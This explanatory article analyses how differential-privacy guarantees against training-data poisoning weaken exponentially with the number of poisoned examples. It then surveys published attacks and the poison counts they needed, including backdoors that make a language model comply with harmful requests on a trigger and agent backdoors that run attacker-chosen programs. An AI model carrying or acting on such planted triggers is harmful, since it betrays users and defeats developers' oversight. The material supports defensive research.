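# Why privacy-derived poisoning guarantees become vacuous at realistic attack sizes

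## How does a privacy guarantee limit someone who poisons the training data?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or removes training examples to alter how the trained model behaves. Differential privacy is a property of certain randomised training procedures, originally meant to protect the people whose records appear in a dataset. It requires that no single example have much effect on the trained model. This applies to poisoned examples too, so training with differential privacy provably limits what an attacker can achieve, whatever the poisoned examples contain. With strict privacy, the limit is strong against one poisoned example, but it weakens exponentially as the attacker adds more. At commonly used privacy settings, it rules out nothing after a handful of poisoned examples.

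### Poisoning, backdoors and the attacker's budget

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, to 2006. Attackers have more opportunities now. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers collect much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where anyone can leave material for a crawler to pick up.

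Some attackers only want to make a model worse overall, while others want to cause one particular error. Goldblum and colleagues cite Venomave, an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system classifies one chosen person's pronunciation of one chosen digit. The system can still work normally on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the damage.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with small yellow stickers to a road-sign classifier's training set, labelled "speed limit". A model that learns the association will still classify ordinary stop signs correctly, but the attacker can make it misclassify a stop sign by putting a sticker on it. A backdoor attack therefore requires a change to the training data and a later change to the input.

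The attacker's budget, k, is the number of training examples the attacker adds, removes or changes. It is a count, not a percentage, so ten poisoned examples mean k = 10 whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion.

### What differential privacy promises

Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra example. These are neighbouring datasets. Run a randomised training procedure M on each. In the standard definition, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, set out for practitioners, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

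Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The two numbers together are the privacy budget. The first, ε, limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome, to a factor of at most e^ε. This is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. If an outcome occurs once in ten thousand training runs on D′, then on D it can occur at most 1.1 times in ten thousand for ε = 0.1, 2.7 times for ε = 1, and 2,981 times, or about 30% of runs, for ε = 8. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, analysts who publish simple statistics from a database typically keep ε below 1, while the usual ceiling in deep learning is about 10.

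The second number, δ, is a small additive allowance. The usual advice is to keep it far below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because a procedure that exposed each record outright with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

The number of changes a poisoning attack makes depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Under some definitions, two datasets are neighbours if one example has been added or removed. Under others, they are neighbours if one example has been replaced. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee for replacements is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. An attacker who relabels five existing examples has therefore made ten changes under the add-or-remove definition.

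### How DP-SGD delivers it

The standard private training method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, built out of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each example in a batch yields a gradient, a vector that gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and the optimiser follows the average. DP-SGD repeats four steps:

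1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately and clip it: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Move the parameters a small step against the resulting noisy average.

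Clipping makes a proof possible because it limits what any one example can add to the sum of gradients to a vector of length at most C. Without that limit, an example's gradient could be arbitrarily large, and an attacker could craft one example that dominates the batch. The noise is meant to hide a shift of length C. The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise to the clipping limit, and a larger σ gives a smaller ε. Random sampling also helps, because an example that is absent from a batch has no direct influence on that step.

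Each training step adds some privacy loss, so the developer has to add up the loss over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues give an example in which every batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training lasts 10,000 steps. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the total is ε ≈ 1.26.

The guarantee extends to anything computed from the finished model without going back to the training data. For example, "the model labels this photograph a speed limit" is true for some parameter settings and false for others. The settings that make it true form a set S of outcomes, and the definition covers every S. The same reasoning applies to the model's error rate on a test set, or the share of stickered stop signs it gets wrong. Computer scientists call this property invariance to post-processing, and it means that a guarantee about the model's parameters is also a guarantee about its behaviour.

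### What one poisoned example can do

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this implies for poisoning. They assume a strong attacker who knows the entire clean training set D, the training procedure and the noise distribution, but not the noise values drawn during training. The attacker can add examples, delete them, or alter their features or labels, up to k examples in all. The training procedure must still run as designed, because an attacker who could switch off the clipping would face no limit.

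The attacker's aim enters through a cost C(θ), which measures how far a trained model θ falls short of what the attacker wants. (This C has nothing to do with the clipping limit.) For a targeted error, the cost could be the model's loss on the target input when the attacker's preferred label counts as the right one. Training is random, so the same poisoned dataset D̃ can produce many different models, and the attacker tries to minimise the average cost over that randomness:

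J(D̃) = E[C(M(D̃))]

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who changes one example can lower J by a factor of at most e^ε, provided that the cost is never negative and δ = 0. The proof uses only the definition of differential privacy and one fact about averages.

Fix a threshold a ≥ 0 and collect all the models whose cost exceeds a. Call this set Θ(a). It is a set of outcomes, and D and D̃ are neighbours, so

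Pr[M(D) ∈ Θ(a)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ Θ(a)]

In words, costly models cannot be more than e^ε times as likely on the clean data as on the poisoned data. This holds for every threshold. Now, the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all a from zero upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Integrating the left side gives J(D), and integrating the right side gives e^ε · J(D̃). Hence J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃), or

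J(D̃) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D)

The argument holds whatever the poisoned example contains, because the privacy definition covers all neighbouring datasets, including the worst one an attacker with full knowledge could find. When δ is above zero, the proof also requires the cost to be at most C̄, and the bound loosens slightly to e^(−ε) · (J(D) − C̄δ).

Ma and colleagues prove a companion result for costs that are never positive, which can represent an attacker's gains. One changed example can multiply the average gain by at most e^ε. Both results apply to a simple targeted attack that succeeds when the model makes the desired error on the target input and fails when the model classifies that input correctly. Suppose the error already happens by chance in 5% of training runs on clean data. The table gives the limits after one changed example, with δ = 0.

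| ε | Attack fails in at least | Attack succeeds in at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% of runs | 5.5% of runs |
| 1 | 34.9% of runs | 13.6% of runs |
| 8 | 0.03% of runs | 14,905% of runs |

Both columns give valid bounds, so the defender may use whichever is tighter. At ε = 1, the right-hand bound is tighter and limits the attacker's success rate to 13.6%. At ε = 8, only the left-hand bound is informative, and it does not rule out a single poisoned example raising the success rate from 5% to 99.97%. For k examples, Ma and colleagues apply the one-example result k times.

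### From averages to single predictions

A bound on J limits an average over training runs, and also over inputs if the cost covers many of them. Someone who relies on a particular prediction may want a guarantee about that prediction. A certificate proves that a given prediction stays the same under every attack of a stated size, and the prediction's certified radius is the largest k for which it has a certificate. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls defences "pointwise" if they issue a certificate for each test point. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) classify the work of Ma and colleagues as a guarantee of overall performance, and credit *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) with extending it to individual predictions.

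Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derive both kinds of guarantee from the same privacy budget. Their setting is federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data, but the reasoning carries over to a single dataset. Let p be the probability, over the randomness of training, that the model gives its most likely label for an input, and let q be the probability of the runner-up. After one change to the data, privacy keeps the favourite's probability at or above e^(−ε)(p − δ) and the runner-up's at or below e^ε q + δ. If the first number exceeds the second, the favourite is still ahead. Rearranged, the condition is

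p > e^(2ε) q + (1 + e^ε)δ

With two possible labels and a negligible δ, a certificate against one changed example then requires p above 55% at ε = 0.1 and above 88% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the runner-up may appear in no more than about one training run in nine million. This condition is stricter than necessary. With only two labels, the runner-up's probability only has to stay below one half after the change, which relaxes the limit at ε = 8 to about one run in 6,000.

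The certificate applies to the label that training produces most often, which a single trained model may not give. In practice, the defender has to train repeatedly, count the labels and use a cautious statistical estimate of p. The defender does not need a clean dataset to do this. If the prediction is provably the same for every dataset within k changes of the one in hand, and the attacker made at most k changes, then the clean dataset would give the same prediction. The bound on average cost is less convenient for a defender without clean data, because it starts from J(D), the cost on clean data.

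In Xie and colleagues' experiments, stricter privacy (a smaller ε) always strengthened the bound on the attacker's average cost, but it improved certificates only up to a point. Beyond that point, the added noise hurt the model so much that p fell towards q and the condition became harder to meet.

Certificates cover backdoors if the defender evaluates them at an input that contains the trigger, such as the photograph of the stop sign with its yellow sticker. The sticker has no special meaning in clean training data, so most models trained on that data should still label the photograph "stop". If p is high enough for a certificate at k, no set of k poisoned examples can make "speed limit" the most likely label for that photograph. The defender does not have to know the trigger in advance, because the calculation works on any input as it arrives.

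Such a certificate guarantees only that the prediction on the stickered photograph matches what clean training would have produced for the same photograph. A clean model might still get it wrong, for example if the sticker hides half the sign. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this with a stricter definition, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the training data and the input both change by a limited amount. Meeting this definition requires randomness at both stages, for example DP-SGD in training and Gaussian noise on the input at prediction time.

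### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it rules out nothing. For example, the bottom right cell of the table limits an attack's success rate to 14,905%, but no success rate can exceed 100% anyway. The arithmetic and the privacy guarantee are both valid, but the defender learns nothing about poisoning from the bound. The condition for a certificate can also become impossible to meet. If the runner-up label has a probability of 1% and ε is 3, then p would have to exceed 4.03, and Xie and colleagues note that no model can meet the condition once the right-hand side exceeds 1.

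A vacuous guarantee leaves open how the model would fare against an actual attacker. A bound of 14,905% is compatible with an attack that always works and with one that never does. Ma and colleagues found that the attacks they built were less effective than their theory allowed.

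## Why does the guarantee weaken exponentially as poisons are added?

Under differential privacy, changing one training example can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. When an attacker changes several examples, these factors multiply, so the factor grows to e^(2ε) for two changes and e^(kε) for k changes. With δ = 0, the limit for eight poisoned examples at ε = 1 is the same as for one poisoned example at ε = 8.

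### From one change to k changes

The guarantee for k changed examples is called group privacy. Its proof turns the clean dataset into the poisoned one by changing one example at a time. Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D₁ the dataset with the first of the attacker's changes, D₂ the dataset with the first two, and so on up to D_k, which contains all of them. No one trains on the intermediate datasets, but each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the one-example guarantee applies to every step.

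Let P₀, P₁, …, P_k be the probabilities that training on each of these datasets gives an outcome in some set S. The first two steps are

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀ + (1 + e^ε)δ

Each further step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps, the allowances add up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which is a geometric series, so

P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

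*Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) states group privacy in this form, and Xie and colleagues use the same formula to extend their certificates from one attacker to k. The argument also works in the opposite direction, so the inequality still holds if P₀ and P_k are swapped.

Suppose an outcome occurs in one of every 10,000 training runs on clean data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0. After three changes to the training data, it can occur in up to 20 of every 10,000 runs. The limit rises to 148 after five changes, 2,981 after eight, and 8,103 after nine. After ten changes, the limit is 22,026, which is more than the total number of runs, so the guarantee no longer restricts how often the outcome can occur.

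In DP-SGD, the noise is meant to hide a shift of length C in the sum of the gradients, the most that one clipped gradient can cause. But clipping limits each gradient separately, so k poisoned examples in the same batch can shift the sum by kC if their gradients point the same way.

Copies of the same example count separately towards k. Steinke and Ullman use this in a proof where they copy every row of a small database k times and run a private procedure on the result, so changing one original row changes k rows of the procedure's input. Likewise, an attacker who posts the same poisoned page at 20 web addresses makes 20 changes if the crawler collects every copy and the developer keeps them all.

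In federated learning, Xie and colleagues consider privacy guarantees for whole users as well as for single examples. With a user-level guarantee, k counts users, so an attacker who controls one user can poison all of that user's data and k is still 1.

### What k changes can do to the attacker's cost

Ma and colleagues apply the same walk to J, the attacker's average cost. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, applying their one-example bound k times gives

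J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

For costs that are never positive, which represent gains, the corresponding bound is J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D), so k changes can multiply the attacker's average gain by at most e^(kε).

The targeted attack in the earlier example succeeds by chance in 5% of training runs on clean data. At ε = 1, the tighter of the two bounds limits its success rate to 13.6% after one change, 36.9% after two and 95.3% after three. At ε = 0.1, the limits reach the same values after 10, 20 and 30 changes.

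Ma and colleagues also solve the inequality for k, which gives the smallest number of changes that could produce a chosen effect. To divide the average cost by τ, or to multiply the average gain by τ, the attacker must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

examples, rounded up to a whole number. A tenfold reduction in cost therefore takes at least 24 changes at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8. A thousandfold reduction takes at least 70, seven and one. These are minimum numbers. The theorem proves that 23 changes are too few for a tenfold reduction at ε = 0.1, but it does not show that 24 would be enough.

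When δ is above zero, the cost must have an upper limit C̄, as in the one-example case. For costs that are never negative, the bound becomes

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. Without δ, the bound gets closer and closer to zero as k grows but never reaches it, so no attacker can guarantee success in every run. With δ, it reaches zero after finitely many changes. For the attack above, which fails in 95% of clean runs, this happens at the 13th change if ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. From then on, the theorem does not rule out an attack that never fails.

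### The certified radius

Group privacy also gives a certificate for a single prediction. If the most likely label has probability p, all the other labels together have probability 1 − p. With δ = 0, k changes can raise this to at most e^(kε)(1 − p), so the top label keeps a probability of at least

1 − e^(kε)(1 − p)

As long as this exceeds one half, the top label still has a majority and the prediction cannot change. Solving for k gives the condition

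k < ln(0.5/(1 − p)) / ε

For p = 0.99, the total probability of the other labels has to grow from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so k must be below 3.9/ε, and the certified radius is the largest whole number that meets this condition. This is the same calculation as the minimum number of changes for τ = 50.

The table gives the radius for three values of p with δ = 0. The last column gives the largest radius any model can have when δ is 10⁻⁵, even if every training run produces the same label.

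| ε | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Maximum for any p, with δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 39 | 62 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At ε = 8, a prediction that 99.9% of training runs agree on has no certificate against even one poisoned example. The add-or-remove definition counts relabelling an example as two changes, so the radius of 39 at ε = 0.1 covers 39 added examples but only 19 relabelled ones.

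Xie and colleagues extend their comparison of the top label (with probability p₁) and the runner-up (with probability p₂) to k changes. With δ = 0, their formula certifies the prediction for

k < (1/2ε) · ln(p₁/p₂)

With only two labels and p₁ = 0.99, this formula gives 2.3/ε, while a bound that also requires the two probabilities to add up to 100% gives 3.9/ε. The radius is therefore 2 instead of 3 at ε = 1, and 22 instead of 39 at ε = 0.1. The formula is looser because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. After three changes at ε = 1, privacy alone allows the top label's probability to fall to 4.9% and the runner-up's to rise to 20.1%. But if the runner-up has at most 20.1%, the top label must have at least 79.9%.

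With more labels, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose the top label has a probability of 60% and forty other labels have 1% each. The majority condition gives only 0.22/ε, because the other labels total 40%. Xie and colleagues' formula gives 2.0/ε, because it compares the top label with the next most likely one, which has only 1%.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* has a more general condition that covers both cases. It certifies the prediction if the best available lower bound on the top label is higher than the best available upper bound on the runner-up. For a top label at 90% and a runner-up at 5%, the certified radius is 1.6/ε under the majority condition, 1.4/ε under Xie and colleagues' formula and 1.9/ε under the general condition. The choice of formula can matter for a particular input, but each radius is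 still a small number divided by ε.

### The bound and the radius shrink at different rates

For a fixed p, the certified radius shrinks about in proportion to 1/ε as privacy gets weaker, even though the factor e^(kε) grows exponentially with ε. For p = 0.99, the radius is 391 at ε = 0.01, 39 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1.

For a fixed ε, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, k, because each one can multiply the probability of a wrong label by up to e^ε. To extend the radius by one, the defender must make the other labels e^ε times rarer on the current training data. At ε = 1, a radius of 39 would require the other labels to appear in fewer than one training run in 170 quadrillion.

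Making the model more consistent therefore increases the limit on k only slowly. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes disagreement ten times rarer but adds only ln(10)/ε, or about 2.3/ε, to the limit. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds the same amount again.

Having to estimate p from repeated training runs also limits the radius in practice. If n independent runs all give the same label, the standard exact method (a Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For a thousand unanimous runs, this bound is 0.993, which gives a radius of 42 at ε = 0.1, 4 at ε = 1 and 0 at ε = 8.

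At ε = 1 and δ = 0, certifying a prediction at this confidence level takes about 275 unanimous runs against three changes and about 304,000 against ten. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists the need to train many models as a limitation of its method, although the defender can train them in parallel and reuse them for every input.

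### What δ takes away

If δ were zero, a model that always gave an input the same label when trained on the given data would have an unlimited radius for that input. Every other label would have probability zero, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, points out that when δ = 0, the guarantee still ensures that exactly the same outcomes remain possible even if all n records change.

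A positive δ removes this protection. The first changed example can give a label that never occurred before a probability of δ. The second can multiply that probability by e^ε and add another δ, and so on. Starting from p = 1, the possible probability of a wrong label after k changes is the additive term from the group privacy formula:

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 12.8% after ten changes, 34.8% after eleven and 94.7% after twelve. The proof therefore guarantees that the top label keeps its majority after eleven changes, but not after twelve. Most of the 34.8% comes from the first change, whose allowance has grown from one in 100,000 to 22%.

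For any p, the full condition is

k < (1/ε) · ln[(0.5 + d)/(1 − p + d)], where d = δ/(e^ε − 1)

The δ term has little effect as long as d is much smaller than 1 − p. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, d is about 0.000006, so a prediction with p = 0.99 still has a radius of 3. The training runs that disagree limit this radius far more than δ does. But δ also imposes a maximum radius, which the defender cannot increase by making the model more consistent.

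Vadhan gives a rule of thumb for this ceiling, as do Steinke and Ullman. The guarantee is meaningful only for groups of up to about ln(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 11.5, close to the exact answer of 11. At ε = 0.1 and the same δ, the rule gives 115, but a majority certificate stops at 85.

Published versions of the group privacy formula also differ in how they simplify the geometric series. Vadhan's tutorial bounds it above by k · e^(kε), which would reduce the ceiling at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ from 11 changes to 8. Vadhan's *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) replaces the factor k with 1/(e^ε − 1), which restores the ceiling to 11.

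A smaller δ raises the ceiling slowly. At ε = 1, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises it from 11 changes to 22. But for a given amount of noise in DP-SGD, a smaller δ also means a larger ε, which lowers the ceiling.

### Why no general proof can do better

The walk from D₀ to D_k assumes that every poisoned example does the maximum damage and that all of them push in the same direction. Some private procedures, such as a simple noisy count, do behave this way.

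Suppose a developer counts the training examples labelled "speed limit" and publishes the count with random noise added. Adding or removing one example changes the true count by at most 1. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density at distance z from the centre is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Shifting the centre by 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the noisy count is differentially private with δ = 0. Shifting it by k changes the density by a factor of up to e^(kε), and the change reaches this full factor at every output above both centres or below both.

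Suppose the true count is 100, ε is 0.1, and the developer's system raises an alarm when the noisy count exceeds 150. On clean data, the noise must exceed 50 to trigger the alarm, which happens with probability ½e^(−5), or 0.34%. If an attacker adds 50 examples with this label, the true count becomes 150 and the probability of an alarm rises to 50%. The probability has grown by a factor of e^5 (about 148), which is exactly e^(kε) for k = 50.

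The certified radius is also exact. If "no alarm" is the prediction, with p = 1 − ½e^(−5), the formula certifies it for every k below 50. With 49 added examples, the alarm has a probability of 45.2%, so "no alarm" is still more likely. With 51, the alarm has a probability of 54.8% and the prediction flips. No proof that uses only ε and p could certify a larger radius, because the result would be false for this procedure.

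The factor e^(kε) gives a looser limit than necessary once an outcome has become likely. If an outcome has probability q, one change can raise it to at most e^ε · q, but also to at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − q), and the second limit is tighter when q is large. A defender can take the changes one at a time and use the tighter limit at each step. For the attack with a 5% baseline, this lowers the limit after three changes at ε = 1 from 95.3% to 76.8%. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the group guarantee from this kind of step-by-step calculation is, in general, the best possible.

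The noisy count reaches this sharper limit too. If the attacker adds 100 examples instead of 50, the alarm goes off in 99.66% of runs, exactly as the step-by-step calculation gives. But the sharper calculation does not extend the majority certificate, because multiplying by e^ε already gives the tighter limit as long as the wrong labels together stay below one half.

These examples show the limit of what can be proved from ε alone. But a single (ε, δ) pair only partly describes the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD uses, so privacy measures that describe the noise more fully can give a larger radius for the same training run.

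## How many poisoned examples have attacks needed?

Most successful attacks in published experiments have needed between about 20 and a few hundred poisoned examples. For language models trained from scratch, the best evidence is that the number lies between 100 and 250 documents, even in a dataset of 260 billion tokens (word fragments). One attack on an image model worked with three poisoned examples, while some more complex behaviours seem to need thousands or more. By comparison, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the privacy bound cannot certify any prediction against more than 11 changes. All of these attacks were on models trained without differential privacy.

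### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch on poisoned data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained each combination of model size, training-set size and number of poisoned documents three times.

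The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

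The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. Earlier work on poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length.

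In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, almost regardless of their share of the data.

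The attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a larger part of each batch. When batches consisted entirely of poisons, it took four batches, or about 4,100 examples. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, so packing many poisons into one step is inefficient. They do not expect such dense batches in realistic attacks.

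### Tens of poisons in fine-tuning

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the result.

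The researchers fitted a curve to their Llama results that gives a 50% success rate at about 17 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. They also looked more closely at one model trained on a dataset with 100 poisons among 1,000 examples. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when they contained the trigger and refused all of them when they didn't.

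They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, using the backdoor that makes the model switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings that an attacker may not know. With 1,000 examples in total, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold reduced the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisons came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 or more still worked very well, but smaller numbers did not.

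Earlier results are in the same range. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's T5 models on about 5,000 examples, roughly 500 from each of ten datasets. They inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to make the models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On 13 tasks not seen in training, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabeled nearly all negative texts that contained the name. As few as 100 poisoned examples had a consistent effect. With that number, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as a model with 770 million parameters. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) likewise reports that attacks in earlier work on language models commonly needed tens of poisoned samples.

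### Image models: from three poisons to several hundred

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers trained from scratch. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image and can only make small changes to training images, whose labels remain correct. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, changing 1% of them (500 images) succeeded in 90% of trials. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million, changing 0.05% (about 640) succeeded in 80%.

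These rates apply to an attacker who knows which type of network the developer will use. On a benchmark that allowed only smaller changes to the images, the basic version of the attack succeeded in 45% of trials with the expected network, ResNet-18, and in 8% with a different one, VGG11. Preparing the poisons using several network types raised the rate for VGG11 to 35%, still with 500 poisons. The attack can succeed with 500 poisons, but that is not a measured minimum, and using more might also have raised the success rate.

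Models that learn from images and their captions have proved easier to attack. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained copies of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 3 million captioned images from the web. With three poisoned pairs in the training data, the model assigned one chosen image to a chosen wrong category in 40% of cases, far above chance given 1,000 possible categories. In a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned examples succeeded in 20% of cases.

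A privacy guarantee can matter against three poisons, because at ε = 1 a prediction on which 99% of training runs agree has a certified radius of exactly three. But the three-poison attack affects only one image, which the attacker has to choose in advance. Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor that makes the model misclassify any image with a small patch in the corner. The backdoor needed 300 poisons among 3 million images to succeed half the time.

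### Does the planted behaviour last?

Pretrained models are trained much further before release, so a backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not reach users. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoors at very different speeds. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

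Training directed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. A developer who does not know what the attacker has planted would include suitable examples only by luck, or through general safety training that happens to cover the behaviour.

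Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger models retain poisoning better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, gave models a preference for one company over a competitor. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million retained less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, and the largest model showed it most often. The backdoor needed a trigger and the preference did not, which may explain part of the difference.

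### Complex behaviours may need more

The figure of 250 documents comes from teaching models to produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to learn. Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, says the finding concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues against generalising further, because the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones and producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly passing on a user's data. In its view, the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not establish that 250 documents would be enough.

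Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. Their models are agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the backdoor makes them download and run a program of the attacker's choice. With 100 billion tokens of pretraining data and 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command for 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, 200 times as many, the figure was 20.0%.

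The result for 2,500 documents comes from a single training run, and a run with about 50,000 documents scored only 0.8%, so the exact numbers at the low end are unreliable. However, the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so 2,500 documents did have an effect. The choice of trigger also made a large difference. The runs above used a string of rare characters, but when the trigger was a type of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, about 500,000 documents gave a success rate of 92.7%.

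Draganov, Dur and colleagues point out in the post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that researchers cannot predict the minimum number of poisoned examples a given behaviour needs, because they have no measure of how difficult a behaviour is to plant. Attacks are known to work with a few hundred poisoned examples, but defenders have no basis for assuming that a smaller number is safe.

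### Count or percentage?

Carlini and Terzis had already seen signs in 2021 that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the dataset. When they kept 300 poisons fixed and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million images, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisons, the backdoor remained strong in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million. This suggests that above some threshold, poisons remain effective however much clean data surrounds them, though smaller numbers can be diluted.

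Not every attack works this way. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned a model on text that covertly made it favour Catholicism. With the percentage of poisons held at 40%, 2,000 poisons mixed with 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

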